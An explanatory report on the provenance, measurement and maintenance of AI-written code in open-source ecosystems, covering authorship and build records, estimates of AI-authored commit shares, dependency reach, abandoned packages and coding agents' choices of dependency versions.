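# Provenance and maintenance of AI-written code in software ecosystems

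## What has to be known about code before anyone can audit it?

Programmers usually assemble most of a program from packages, which are units of reusable software published under a name and version number, and then write the part specific to their purpose. The packages, the people who maintain them and the public registries that distribute them make up a software ecosystem. Much of this code is open source, which means anyone may read it, copy it and propose changes to it.

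In the last few years, language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, have written a growing share of this code. AI-written code means code that a language model produced, even if a person edited it afterwards. It goes into the same packages as other code, often unlabeled. Somebody then has to keep it working for years, and anyone who relies on it may need to find out what it does and whether to trust it.

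### From a commit to an installed package

Suppose Ana wrote a JavaScript web application for booking courts at her tennis club, and she gives it away so that other clubs can add it to their websites. She wrote the few hundred lines that handle the booking rules and confirmation emails. The calendar comes from a package that a stranger wrote.

When the clocks go forward in spring, the application starts to show bookings at the wrong hour. Ben, who runs the website of another club, wants to fix this. He can edit the source code (the text that programmers read and write) by hand, or he can describe the problem to a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little human input. Either way, the result is a commit, a recorded change to the source code with a name, a date and a short message. Ben does not have permission to alter Ana's project, so he opens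 a pull request, a proposed change that waits for her decision. As the project's maintainer, Ana can accept changes and publish releases. She reads Ben's change, perhaps asks him why he did it that way, and merges it.

Other clubs usually run a file built from the source code that Ana reviewed, not the source code itself. To make this file, a build system fetches the packages that the application needs, converts the code into a form that suits web browsers and servers, and packs the result. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades the protection of builds and source histories. It classifies even a ZIP file of source code as a package rather than source, because whoever made it from a commit could have changed something in the process.

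Ana then publishes the file on a registry, a public store such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. SLSA's *Terminology* describes a registry as a lookup from names to files. Ana's package keeps the same name for years, but each published file never changes, so she releases a new version by pointing the name to a new file. Whoever controls the lookup therefore decides what every user of the name receives, and someone who carefully read last month's version can't be certain what this month's contains.

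A third club now installs the application with one command. The package manager, the program that carries out the command, downloads Ana's file and her application's dependencies, the packages it needs to work. The calendar package needs another package for handling dates, which needs a third for time zones. These last two are transitive dependencies. Ana never chose them, and the third club has probably never heard of them, but they run on the club's server. Real projects have many more packages than this one. npm's *Generating provenance statements*, a page of instructions for people who publish packages, includes sample output from a check on a project with 1,267 packages.

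### Three records of the same application

Suppose bookings go wrong again in the autumn, and the third club wants to know why. It might ask who wrote the clock fix, whether the file on its server came from Ana's source code, and whether a package the software depends on has a known fault. Each question needs a different record to answer it. People use "provenance" loosely for all three, which causes a lot of confusion.

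Authorship provenance is a record of which person or AI tool wrote a piece of source code. It usually goes in the commit message, for instance in a commit trailer, a labelled line at the end. If Ben's commit names the tool and the model he used, the club can look for other commits from the same model and check whether they mishandle time in the same way. Diomidis Spinellis's *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) recommends such records because they help developers find the cause of a fault long after someone wrote the code, and locate other faults with a similar cause. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, debated such records in 2025. Steve Rostedt wanted to use them to find patterns of bugs from a particular tool, and Laurent Pinchart wanted to use them to trace copyright problems (Corbet, 2025, *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*).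 But nobody can tell from an authorship record whether the clock fix is correct, since careful programmers and models can both get such a fix right or wrong.

Build provenance is a record of which source, build system and steps produced a published file. GitHub's *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) compares it to tracing the chain of owners of a painting. In npm's version, a cloud build service produces a statement that links the package to its source code and build instructions, and a cryptographic signature protects the statement against later changes. A signed, machine-readable statement of this kind is called an attestation. The third club can use it to check whether the file on its server came from the commit that Ana merged, but not whether that commit was any good. npm warns that a package with provenance may still contain malicious code.

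Build provenance does not trace code back to its author. SLSA defines source as whatever persons have "directly authored or reviewed" and treats it as the beginning of the chain. If a coding agent writes a commit and a developer merges it unread, no person has authored or reviewed it, so strictly it is not source. The build system will still turn it into a package with a valid signature.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists what a program is made of, in a format that other software can read. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and 17 partner agencies set out what an SBOM should contain in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). They describe it as a nested list of ingredients, where each ingredient may have its own ingredients, and they want it to cover transitive dependencies. For the booking application, it would show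 the calendar package, the date package under it and the time-zone package under that. If somebody announces a dangerous fault in one version of the time-zone package, the third club can check the list to see whether it has that version. In CISA's account, the club should also have no cause to worry about a component that is not on the list.

A list of components would not reveal a fault in Ana's own few hundred lines, because it does not describe the quality of any component. Copied code is harder still to detect. If Ben's agent had copied a date function from another project instead of adding that project as a dependency, a tool that lists installed packages would not detect it. CISA regards copied code as effectively a dependency and suggests including it in the list, but someone has to know the code was copied first.

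SLSA compares an SBOM to the label on a food packet, and protected builds to the hygiene rules and sealed lids that make the label believable. In this comparison, authorship provenance would add the cook's name. An application can have flawless records of all three kinds and still work incorrectly, for example by showing the wrong hour.

### What an audit needs, and who keeps the code working

A person can audit shared software when they can establish what the code does, where it came from and who is responsible for it. Provenance records mostly help establish where it came from. To establish what the code does, someone has to read it, test it or prove properties of it.

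Taking responsibility for code involves more than signing it. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* allows only a human to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the work under the project's licence. That human must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. In the 2025 debate, the kernel developer Al Viro said that behind any patch (a proposed change to the code), whatever its origin, "there must be somebody able to handle active questioning". LLVM, a large open-source project that makes tools for building compilers, similarly lets contributors use any tool they like, but treats them as the authors and requires them to be able to answer questions during review.

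When Ben wrote his own code, he worked out the solution and answered for it. When he uses a coding agent, he still answers for the code, but the model worked out the solution and he may not have followed its reasoning.

An audit also goes out of date because the code keeps changing. Maintenance burden is the continuing work of reviewing changes, fixing faults, updating dependencies and answering reports. For Ana, it includes checking her application against each new release of the calendar package and writing back to a club whose emails have stopped. Pull requests are only part of this work. *Respectful open source* (2026) points out that bug reports, feature requests, support questions and automatic updates from bots all arrive in the same inbox, and that the senders all assume somebody has time to look. Accepting a change adds more work, because the project then has to maintain it. GitHub's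 *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* says that the contributor may get the credit while the maintainer gets the burden.

### Does it matter that a machine wrote it?

One reason to think so is the number of pull requests. GitHub's annual activity report, *Octoverse*, gave an average of 43.2 million merged pull requests a month in its 2025 edition. In the year to September 2026 the total was 1.3 billion, or about 108 million a month, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Agents wrote the first draft of over 40% of that September's pull requests, up from 17% in March. These figures cover all of GitHub and do not show the load on any one maintainer. Still, a change that takes seconds to generate can take an evening to check, and Ana has no more time for checking than before.

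Another problem is that the person who submits a change may not understand it. In Corbet's report, the kernel developer David Hildenbrand worried that contributors would simply pass his questions on to the tool. The Zig programming language project says this has happened to it. *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) describes pull requests that looked fine until the follow-up discussion showed that the author was relaying a model's mistaken answers. Some of these pull requests explicitly claimed that no language model was involved. An auditor who later asks such an author for an explanation will not get a useful one. The problem is older than language models, though. Viro noted that many developers had for years been sending in machine-generated patches they did not understand, and called the new tools "a force multiplier" for them.

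Maintainers have also lost a signal that contributions gave when writing a change took real work. Before language models, LLVM's maintainers would often review anything that came in, because posting a change suggested that its author might stay and help for years. Cro explains that writing a change is often less work for a maintainer than coaching a newcomer through it, and that coaching is worthwhile only if the newcomer comes back, becomes trusted and looks after the code once it is in. Zig therefore gives more weight to the person than to the first pull request. A polished first pull request from a model is poor evidence about the person, and Zig bans AI contributions altogether. Cro grants that someone could use a language model and still be a valuable contributor, so the ban is a judgement about what is likely, based on one project's experience. LLVM's *[docs] Add human-in-the-loop policy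 for tool-assisted contributions* records a similar experience, a rise in nuisance contributions during 2025, but that project chose to allow the tools and hold the contributor to account. The old signal was also imperfect. GitHub notes that the effort once needed to contribute did not guarantee quality and kept many people out.

Others hold that the quality of code doesn't depend on who wrote it. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and makes the final decisions about its kernel, defended this view in July 2026. In posts quoted in Virtualization Review's *Linux Creator Plants Foot on AI Open Source Contribution Issue* (2026), Torvalds called AI a tool like any other, said that the kernel project decides "primarily based on technical merit", and told those who object that they could copy the code and develop it separately. Torvalds added that critics of AI's mistakes should look at their own.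 On this view, Ana should read the clock fix, test it against a spring and an autumn date, and merge it if it works.

One of SLSA's guiding principles, "Trust code, not individuals", also supports this view. The reason given is that code is static and can be analyzed, while people make mistakes, lose their passwords and sometimes act in bad faith. The principle is about people who can publish packages, but the same reasoning applies to AI. Machine-made code is also hard to define. Ts'o (2026), in *Quote of the week*, observes that neural networks were helping to pick out bug fixes for the long-term versions of the kernel as early as 2018, so banning everything AI-assisted tools had touched would mean going back to a very old kernel.

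Torvalds qualifies his position by admitting that AI tools can be painful for maintainers' workloads, and the kernel's own rules ask contributors to disclose substantial AI help and require a human to sign. Everyone in the dispute wants someone to answer for the code, but they disagree about whether knowing the author helps a reviewer learn anything that isn't evident from the code. If Ana can read and test every change thoroughly, it probably helps her little. If she has forty changes waiting and time for five, she has to choose where to look hardest. Knowing which ones a model wrote would then help, provided that Spinellis is right that humans and AI fail in different ways.

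## How much of the code in shared software is written by AI?

Published figures for the share of AI-written code range from under 1% to 75%. They differ so much mainly because they cover different code and count different things.

The share of code written by AI can change depending on whether we count commits, pull requests or lines. Suppose a project accepts ten commits in a month. People wrote nine of them by hand, at ten lines each, and submitted them in two pull requests. A coding agent wrote the tenth, which changes 210 lines, and a developer submitted it in a separate pull request. AI then wrote 10% of the month's commits, a third of its pull requests and 70% of its lines.

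Researchers and companies estimate the share of code written by AI in four ways. Some researchers count the labels that coding agents and their users leave in commits or pull requests. Some train classifiers to predict from the wording and structure of a change whether an agent wrote it. Others ask developers how much of their code is written by AI, and a few large companies publish a figure for their own code.

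| Method | What it counts | Unit | Which way it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers | Changes with a label that names an AI tool | Usually a commit, sometimes a pull request or a whole project | Mostly too low, because people can leave the label off |
| Classifiers | Changes that resemble known AI output | Usually a commit | Either way, and too high where AI-written code is rare |
| Surveys | Developers' own guesses | A share of "code", with no fixed unit | Either way |
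| Company statements | Whatever the company calls AI-generated | New code at that company | Hard to tell, though a company that sells AI has a reason to prefer a high figure |

Counts based on markers can also overestimate how much code AI wrote, because a trailer covers a whole commit, even if the model wrote two lines of it and a person wrote the other fifty.

### Markers in the packages that others depend on

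Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the packages that other software depends on most, across sixteen registries. A scan in August 2026 covered the 5,682 GitHub repositories behind those packages. It searched for four kinds of marker: an AI agent as the commit's author, an AI tool in a Co-Authored-By trailer, an AI tool in an Assisted-By trailer, and attribution lines that some tools add in their own format. It excluded merge commits, which mostly just join two lines of work.

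In the year to 29 July 2026, 17,279 of 589,798 commits (2.93%) carried a marker. The monthly share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. It passed 5% in March and has stayed near that level since.

Most of the marked commits came from a few projects. Ten repositories supplied 40.8% of them, and a hundred supplied 84.9%. Only 687 of the 3,533 repositories with any commits that year had a marked one, so the typical package shows no AI involvement. The marked share also varied by registry, at 6.84% for NuGet (Microsoft's .NET languages), 3.72% for npm, 2.57% for PyPI and 1.60% for Maven (Java). But Microsoft's own repositories supplied 95.6% of NuGet's marked commits, and without them NuGet's share falls to 0.88%.

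A rising count of labels could mean that people use AI more or that they label it more. Nearly all of the year's increase came from commits in which a person declared AI help. Agents committing under their own names made up 0.40% of commits at the start and 0.41% at the end. The jump in February and March came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Commits with its co-author trailer rose from 97 in December to 2,037 in March, while those with the trailer of Cursor, a rival tool, rose from 1 to 48. Anthropic released two new models that February. This looks more like growing use of one tool than a general increase in labelling, although a change in how Claude Code's users set it up would produce the same pattern.

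### Why RedMonk found less than 1%

*Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, reports a much lower figure for the first half of 2026. Fewer than 1% of about 24,000 commits in fifteen widely used projects carried an AI marker, compared with 4.13% in the critical packages over the same six months.

RedMonk counted only two kinds of marker, agent authors and co-author trailers. It also chose different projects: five small, five medium and five large by number of contributors. It favored projects written in C because many of the most critical small projects use that language. Applying both sets of markers to both samples, with merge commits excluded, can show which difference matters more.

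| Sample | RedMonk's two kinds of marker | All four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 projects (17,323 commits) | 94 commits, 0.54% | 182 commits, 1.05% |
| Critical packages (308,354 commits) | 11,002 commits, 3.57% | 12,720 commits, 4.13% |

RedMonk found less mainly because it sampled different projects. Switching from its projects to the critical packages adds about three percentage points with either set of markers, while searching for more kinds of marker adds about half a point in either sample. The critical packages include many smaller, newer and company-run projects, which may be quicker to adopt AI tools.

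The extra markers still matter in a small sample such as RedMonk's fifteen projects, where they nearly double the count. Two of those projects supplied 73% of the marked commits, and almost half had none. With so few commits, one enthusiastic maintainer could change the result. RedMonk presents its figure as a minimum and expects it to rise.

### Other samples and other units

A later study, *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established GitHub repositories, up to the end of August 2026. About 6% of the commits from June 2025 onwards carried the signature of one of five coding agents. That is twice the yearly figure for the critical packages, even though Horikawa and colleagues looked for fewer tools. Much of the difference is probably again due to the sample, which included only repositories that had already received a pull request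 from an agent.

Their data also allow a rough comparison between counting commits and counting lines. Agents account for about 5.5% of changed lines, slightly less than their share of commits, even though the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines and the median human commit 21. The average human commit changed roughly 720 lines, far above the median, so a small number of enormous commits dominate the total. A share of lines can therefore depend heavily on a few bulk changes.

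The number of AI-written commits found also depends on the search method. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched an archive of more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to the autumn of 2025. Searching only for the tool's account name, the kind of signal most adoption studies rely on, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. In projects with at least one commit marked as AI-assisted, such commits grew from 1.6% of the total in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. These percentages exclude projects with no such commits, so they don't represent open source as a whole.

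AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) found that the share of pull requests with an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026 across a million repositories classed as critical. The May figure is about double the share of marked commits in the most-depended-on packages that month, but the two lists of repositories differ, and the pull request count includes proposals that maintainers rejected.

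An agent's label may also survive in pull requests but not in commits, or the reverse. Many projects squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which can erase the agent's name from the commit record. Khosravani and Mockus compared their own counts with a separate census of pull requests. OpenAI's Codex had 814,522 pull requests in that census but left traces in only 843 commits. Claude Code had 850,157 commits but only 5,137 pull requests. Someone who counted only commits would conclude that hardly anyone used Codex. The GitHub-wide figure of over 40% of pull requests in September 2026 includes hobby projects that nobody else installs, so it is weak evidence about critical packages.

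Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) counted whole projects in *Agentic Much?*, searching 128,018 active GitHub projects for any trace of a coding agent, such as a marked commit or a file of instructions for the agent. They found traces in 22.20% of the projects on 21 February 2026 and in 31.63% by the end of May. A single trace is enough for a project to count, so these figures measure how many projects have tried an agent, and the share of their code written by agents could be much smaller. Among projects with visible agent files, about a third had no marked commits and about a fifth had marks on more than 20% of their commits. Such files appeared in 26% of projects up to a year old, but only 8% of those more than a decade old. If RedMonk's C projects are mostly old, their age would help explain its low count.

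Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, searched 14,785 repositories, as they stood in February 2024, for places where developers mentioned using ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot to produce something. They found 1,292 mentions in 156 repositories, about 1% of the sample. A single project accounted for 1,008 of these because its developers repeatedly pasted Copilot's pull request summaries into their commit messages. In early 2024, coding agents were not yet in common use, and earlier tools that completed a line or a function left no record unless a developer chose to write one.

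### Recognizing AI-written code without a label

When a commit has no label, a classifier can use only the code and the commit message. Horikawa and colleagues removed the labels from 2.7 million commits and tested whether classifiers could still identify the ones written by agents. The best classifier had an AUC of 0.859, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. AUC is the chance that a classifier rates a random agent commit as more likely to be an agent's than a random human commit.

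Agents had signed 5.9% of the commits in the study, or 59 in every 1,000. At the threshold the researchers chose, the classifier would flag about 88 commits per 1,000, of which 29 would be signed by agents and 59 would be unsigned. It would miss the other 30 signed commits. Counting the flagged commits would therefore give an estimate of nearly 9% instead of 5.9%. Some of the 59 apparent mistakes may be AI-written, since the researchers had to treat every unsigned commit as human.

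The classifiers relied largely on length rather than on the code itself. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one. On commits of similar size, the best classifier's score for Claude Code fell from 0.860 to 0.600. It scored 0.524 on Claude Code commits when its training data included none from that tool. New agents appear often, so this would be a regular problem in practice. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose language model, did about as well as the trained classifiers without special training.

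Horikawa and colleagues conclude that classifiers can help a reviewer decide which commits to read first but cannot replace a record made at the time. A classifier would be some help to Ana, who has forty changes waiting, but she could not use it to find out how much of her project AI wrote.

### What developers and companies report

Surveys give far higher shares than counts based on markers. DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) puts the AI-written share at 52.7% for the second quarter of 2026, based on developers at more than 500 organizations that use DX's software for measuring engineering work. It shows the share rising from 24% in the last quarter of 2025 to 34% and then 52%.

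DX bases this figure on how much of their merged code developers believe AI wrote (*AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, 2026). *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (DX, 2026) defines such code as code that AI generated "without major human rewrites", so a function that a language model produced and a person heavily reworked would not count. DX expects errors in both directions, because developers may overlook what a fully autonomous agent did, or exaggerate their use of AI if they think their employer wants to see it. DX therefore treats the answers as an estimate of how much coding work people hand over to AI, not a literal measure of AI's output.

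DX's published results for the same quarter also vary. For the first quarter of 2026, different DX publications give about 30%, 27.4% and 34%. For the quarter before, DX's *AI-Assisted Engineering Q4 Impact Report* gives 22%, while the later report gives 24%. These differences of several points are too large to ignore, but they are smaller than the rise to over 50%.

Sonar, which makes code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 technology professionals. They estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). That is well above DX's figures for the end of that year, perhaps partly because "significantly assisted" includes code that a person typed with a model's help.

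The 75% figure comes from Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated three quarters of the company's new code, up from half the previous autumn, with engineers approving the results. The figure excludes the large amount of older code that Google still runs. Google may not publish a newer figure. Fraga (2026) reports in *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* that by October Pichai considered the percentage no longer relevant and Google was tracking productivity and quality instead.

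None of these figures measures shared packages. Companies can pay for AI tools and press their staff to use them, whereas volunteers maintain many popular packages and some projects ban AI contributions. The share of code written by AI could well be lower in packages than in companies. But unlabelled AI code would also make the share in packages look lower, and the figures so far can't separate the two explanations.

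### Correcting for code that nobody labels

If one knew how often people label AI-written commits, the correction would be simple. Call the disclosure rate d, the fraction of AI-written commits that carry a marker. If nobody puts a marker on a hand-written commit, the observed share equals the true share multiplied by d, and so

true share = observed share ÷ d.

If AI wrote 200 of 1,000 commits and people labelled half of those, a scan would find 100, or 10%. Dividing 10% by 0.5 gives back the true 20%. For the critical packages, where the observed share in the first half of 2026 was 4.13%, the result depends almost entirely on what one assumes:

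| Assumed disclosure rate | Implied AI-written share of commits |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.1% |
| 65% | 6.4% |
| 50% | 8.3% |
| 25% | 16.5% |
| 14% | 29.5% |
| 10% | 41.3% |

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged as "slop", meaning low-quality AI output. Contributors disclosed AI use in 14% of them. Dividing 4.13% by that rate gives about 30%, but this only illustrates how much AI use could be hidden.

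The rate comes from the wrong group, contributors whose pull requests were flagged. Projects rarely merged those pull requests, whereas the 4.13% consists of merged commits, many of them probably by regular contributors with different habits. Maintainers also decided what to flag, sometimes only because a change looked machine-made to them, so some flagged contributors may not have used AI at all. Disclosing AI use may itself have affected the chance of being flagged. A contributor can also disclose AI use in a pull request's description without marking the commit. Two repositories supplied 42% of the cases.

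Instruction files for coding agents also help estimate how often projects use agents without marking their commits. Of the 353 critical repositories with such a file, 228 (65%) also had a marked commit during the year. Robbes and colleagues found 61% in their much larger sample, and Khosravani and Mockus found 64% for Claude's files. Robbes and colleagues used their figure for the same kind of correction, assuming that projects without agent files hide their commits just as often. They divided the number of projects detected only through commits by 0.61, which raised their February estimate from 22.20% to 28.66%. They call the result a very rough approximation.

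If the 65% disclosure rate also held for commits in the critical packages, the true share of AI-written commits there would be only 6.4%. That is probably too low, because a project counts as disclosing even if it labels one commit and leaves a hundred unlabelled. But some projects may have added an instruction file and never used the agent, which would bias the estimate upward.

Disclosure depends on the tool, its settings and the project's rules, and it can change from month to month, so a single rate for all packages would be a simplification. The climb from 0.48% to 5.32% overstates the growth of AI-written code if the disclosure rate rose during the year, and understates it if the rate fell. Xiao and colleagues point out that only the companies that make the tools have detailed records of which suggestions developers accepted. Matching those records to the commits in a random sample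 of packages would give a measured disclosure rate.

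## How far does a fault in one package spread?

A fault in a package, whether a person or an AI wrote it, can harm only the software that uses the package. Some packages have a handful of users, while a few support a large part of a registry. To tell them apart, researchers represent a registry as a directed graph, in which each package is a point and each dependency is an arrow from a package to one it needs. Faults spread against the arrows, from a package to whatever depends on it.

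### Reach in a registry of eight packages

Suppose a tiny registry holds Ana's booking application, the calendar, date and time-zone packages it depends on, and four other packages. The application sends its emails through a mailer, which uses a package that fills in templates. An invoicing package uses the same template package, along with one called pad, which adds spaces or zeros to the front of text.

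*Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) defines a package's reach as all the packages that depend on it, either directly or through other packages.

| Package | Depends on | Packages in its reach | Size of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| booking | calendar, mailer | none | 0 |
| invoices | templates, pad | none | 0 |
| calendar | dates | booking | 1 |
| mailer | templates | booking | 1 |
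| dates | timezones | calendar, booking | 2 |
| timezones | none | dates, calendar, booking | 3 |
| templates | none | mailer, booking, invoices | 3 |
| pad | none | invoices | 1 |

A maintainer's reach is the union of the reaches of all the packages that person can publish:

reach(m) = ⋃ reach(p), taken over every package p that m can publish.

Say Chen maintains timezones and templates. Each reaches three packages, but both reach booking, which counts only once, so Chen's reach is five. Dana maintains only pad and has a reach of one.

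Chen now uses pad inside timezones, so that an offset from standard time appears as "05:30" instead of "5:30". This adds one arrow to the graph. Pad's reach grows from one package to five: invoices, timezones, dates, calendar and booking. Dana can now break Ana's application, although neither of them has changed anything and Ana may never have heard of pad.

npm had a package much like Dana's, called left-pad, which was only a few lines long. In March 2016 its owner removed it from the registry. According to Decan, Mens and Grosjean (2017), in *An Empirical Comparison of Dependency Network Evolution in Seven Software Packaging Ecosystems*, this broke more than 5,000 packages that depended on it transitively, over 2% of npm at the time. Some of their maintainers had not known that they depended on it.

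### Studies of real registries

Zimmermann and colleagues computed these measures for npm as of April 2018, when it had 676,539 packages and about 4.5 million dependencies. The average package had 2.8 direct dependencies but about 80 in total, so anyone who installed it was trusting all of those packages and about 40 maintainers. The five packages with the greatest reach each affected between 134,774 and 166,086 others, or 20% to 25% of the registry.

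They also counted 391 maintainers who could each affect more than 10,000 packages, up from 59 in 2015. To measure how many packages a group could affect, they started with the maintainer who reached the most packages and repeatedly added whoever brought in the most new ones. Twenty people were enough to reach more than half of npm. This method doesn't always find the group with the greatest reach, so a different twenty might reach more.

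Decan and colleagues compared seven registries with more than 830,000 packages between them. In npm, NuGet and Cargo (Rust's registry), the median package with any dependencies had two direct ones. Counting transitive dependencies, the medians rose to 21, 27 and 41. Many of these dependencies are several steps away. The npm package co, for example, had 2,507 direct dependents and 51,497 indirect ones, and more than half of the indirect ones were at least five steps from it.

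The registries differed partly because of their rules. CRAN, which serves the statistical language R, requires packages to work with the latest release of everything they depend on. It checks this daily and archives packages whose maintainers do not fix a failure in time. CRAN had shallower dependency trees than most of the others, and Decan and colleagues think its stricter policy is the likely reason.

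By September 2023, npm had 3.9 million packages, nearly six times as many as in the 2018 study. In *Original Sin of npm*, Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample from that list and traced the dependencies of 1,077,946 packages. They found that 21.6% had a known vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit, in at least one of the packages involved. Seven vulnerabilities accounted for a quarter of all cases, and 23 for half. On average, a fix came almost five years after the release of the first vulnerable version, and the public announcement came about 19 days after the fix.

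In an earlier study, Zimmermann and colleagues reported that for most of npm's history, 30% to 40% of packages relied on code with an unpatched flaw. The newer figure from Robinson and colleagues is lower, but it doesn't show that npm has become safer, because they checked the particular versions a user would install, whereas Zimmermann and colleagues traced dependencies only by package name.

In other registries too, a few packages account for most of the impact. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (2026) simulated changes in the upkeep of PyPI packages and attributed about 80% of the total effect on the registry to 0.10% of the packages. A reviewer with limited time could therefore cover much of the risk by reading a small set of packages closely.

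Version rules also determine whether a fault spreads. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated malicious updates on a network of 1.57 million npm packages and counted only dependencies that would accept the new release. Developers can "pin" a dependency by accepting only one exact version. If Ana pins the calendar, a bad new release of the calendar cannot reach her. But if the calendar accepts any new release of dates, a bad release of dates can still reach her. A lock file prevents this in her own installation by fixing the version of every dependency, including the transitive ones. It also keeps out repairs until she regenerates it.

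Both recent npm studies took their packages from the September 2023 list. Coding agents were not yet in common use then, so the studies can't show how agents have changed the network.

### Packages that nobody looks after

A fix can spread through the same network as a fault, but only if someone publishes it. In *weekend at bernies*, Nesbitt (2026) examined 5,874 repositories behind the most-used packages of sixteen registries. The sample came from the same index as the August scan for AI markers. Nesbitt looked for signs that someone would respond to a report, rather than just counting commits, because a finished forty-line package may need no commits for years.

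| Status | What happened in the past year | Share of repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Regular commits by people, or a new release | 48.8% |
| Dormant | Little development, but someone with write access closed an issue, merged a change or made a commit | 20.2% |
| Dead | The owner had archived the repository, or people filed issues or pull requests and nobody with write access acted | 12.1% |
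| Unknown | Nobody filed anything and nothing happened | 18.9% |

The share of dead repositories may be an underestimate, since probably no one maintains some of the unknown repositories either. Of the 713 dead repositories, 391 were not archived and still accepted bug reports. Nesbitt, in *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*, calls the usual cause a "ghost maintainer", someone who moved on without handing the project over or closing it. Several of the most-used dead packages are tiny npm utilities such as fast-deep-equal, each with three to five million repositories depending on it.

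Even when somebody writes a fix, it may never reach users. Among the packages Nesbitt classed as dead or dormant, 1,414 had only one account with permission to publish. If that account's owner has left, a correct patch can sit in a pull request indefinitely. Linux distributions have packagers who apply such patches themselves, but npm and PyPI have nobody in that role. Nesbitt found that 110 security advisories for critical packages had no fixed version to install.

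An abandoned package can also block a fix to a package that is still maintained. Suppose nobody maintains the calendar any more and it accepts only version 2 of dates. If version 3 fixes a flaw in dates, Ana's application can't get that fix through the calendar.

Nesbitt argues that AI makes this problem more urgent. For years, hardly anyone would spend an afternoon searching an old string utility for flaws. A language model can now do so at almost no cost, so unattended packages will receive more reports, both valid and false.

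### When the faulty function never runs

Reach overstates the harm from an ordinary bug because software rarely uses everything in a package. If pad has a faulty function for centering text and invoices calls only the function that adds leading zeros, the bug cannot affect invoices. A scanner that compares the list of dependencies with a database of known flaws would still raise an alert.

Reachability analysis is meant to remove such alerts by tracing which functions a program can call. *FIKA* (2026) compares its own analysis with that of Semgrep, a code scanner, on several Java projects. In the runtime module of Apache Flink, a data-processing system, Semgrep classed 31 known vulnerabilities as reachable or undetermined. FIKA found only four places where the module's code called one of the vulnerable functions.

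But a tool can also miss real calls, because some programs work out a function's name only while they run, and the name never appears in the source code. *When Static Reachability Says No* (2026) cites an earlier study of OpenMRS, a medical records system, in which static analysis had classed certain dependencies as unused, yet the project's own tests ran the vulnerable code for 11 alerts. A negative result is therefore a good reason to deal with other alerts first, but not to ignore the flaw permanently.

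A malicious package, however, can do harm even if none of its functions are reachable from the program. Zimmermann and colleagues explain that an npm package can run a script during installation with the user's own permissions.

### Which packages and versions do agents choose?

A coding agent changes the graph whenever it adds, removes or updates a dependency. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents. The agents imported a package or a built-in library in 29.5% of them but added a new dependency in only 1.3%, so they mostly used what the project already had. The new dependencies were often testing and development tools, which usually don't run in the finished software.

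Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, counted 53,277 dependency changes by agents in the same collection of pull requests. About 24,000 of these (45%) were additions, whereas Twist and Zhang counted 2,128. Singla and colleagues covered more languages, but that alone is unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference. The two teams must have counted additions differently, so it remains unclear how quickly agents are making the network denser.

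Singla and colleagues also checked whether the chosen versions had flaws that were already public at the time.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Added or updated dependencies with a known vulnerability | 2.46% | 1.64% |
| Vulnerable choices that need a major upgrade to fix | 36.8% | 12.9% |
| Dependency changes that fixed a vulnerability | 826 | 1,975 |
| Dependency changes that introduced one | 924 | 659 |

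A major upgrade often changes how a package works, so the developer may have to rewrite code that uses it. For 87% of the vulnerable versions the agents chose, a safe version already existed. The agents and people may have had different tasks, which weakens the comparison between them. If people more often opened pull requests to repair security problems, they would have made more fixes even if agents chose versions just as carefully.

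Agents have improved since those pull requests, but they still sometimes choose versions from memory. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) gave two agents 60 programming tasks, three times each, without mentioning any package. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, declared an outdated version in 29% of the 146 runs where it used the expected package. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in OpenCode, did so in 39% of its 139 such runs.

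Much of this comes from GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for automated builds. No standard command adds the latest version of an action to a project, and both agents wrote an old version number from memory in all 30 of their GitHub Actions runs. Without those runs, the rates fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. For npm and PyPI, where the agents mostly used commands that look up the current release, neither agent declared an outdated version. An agent's tools therefore seem to matter at least as much as its model.

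The agents sometimes chose an old version on purpose to stay compatible with an old system, and an old version is not necessarily dangerous. But Sharma and colleagues cite an earlier finding that systems with outdated dependencies were four times as likely to have security issues.

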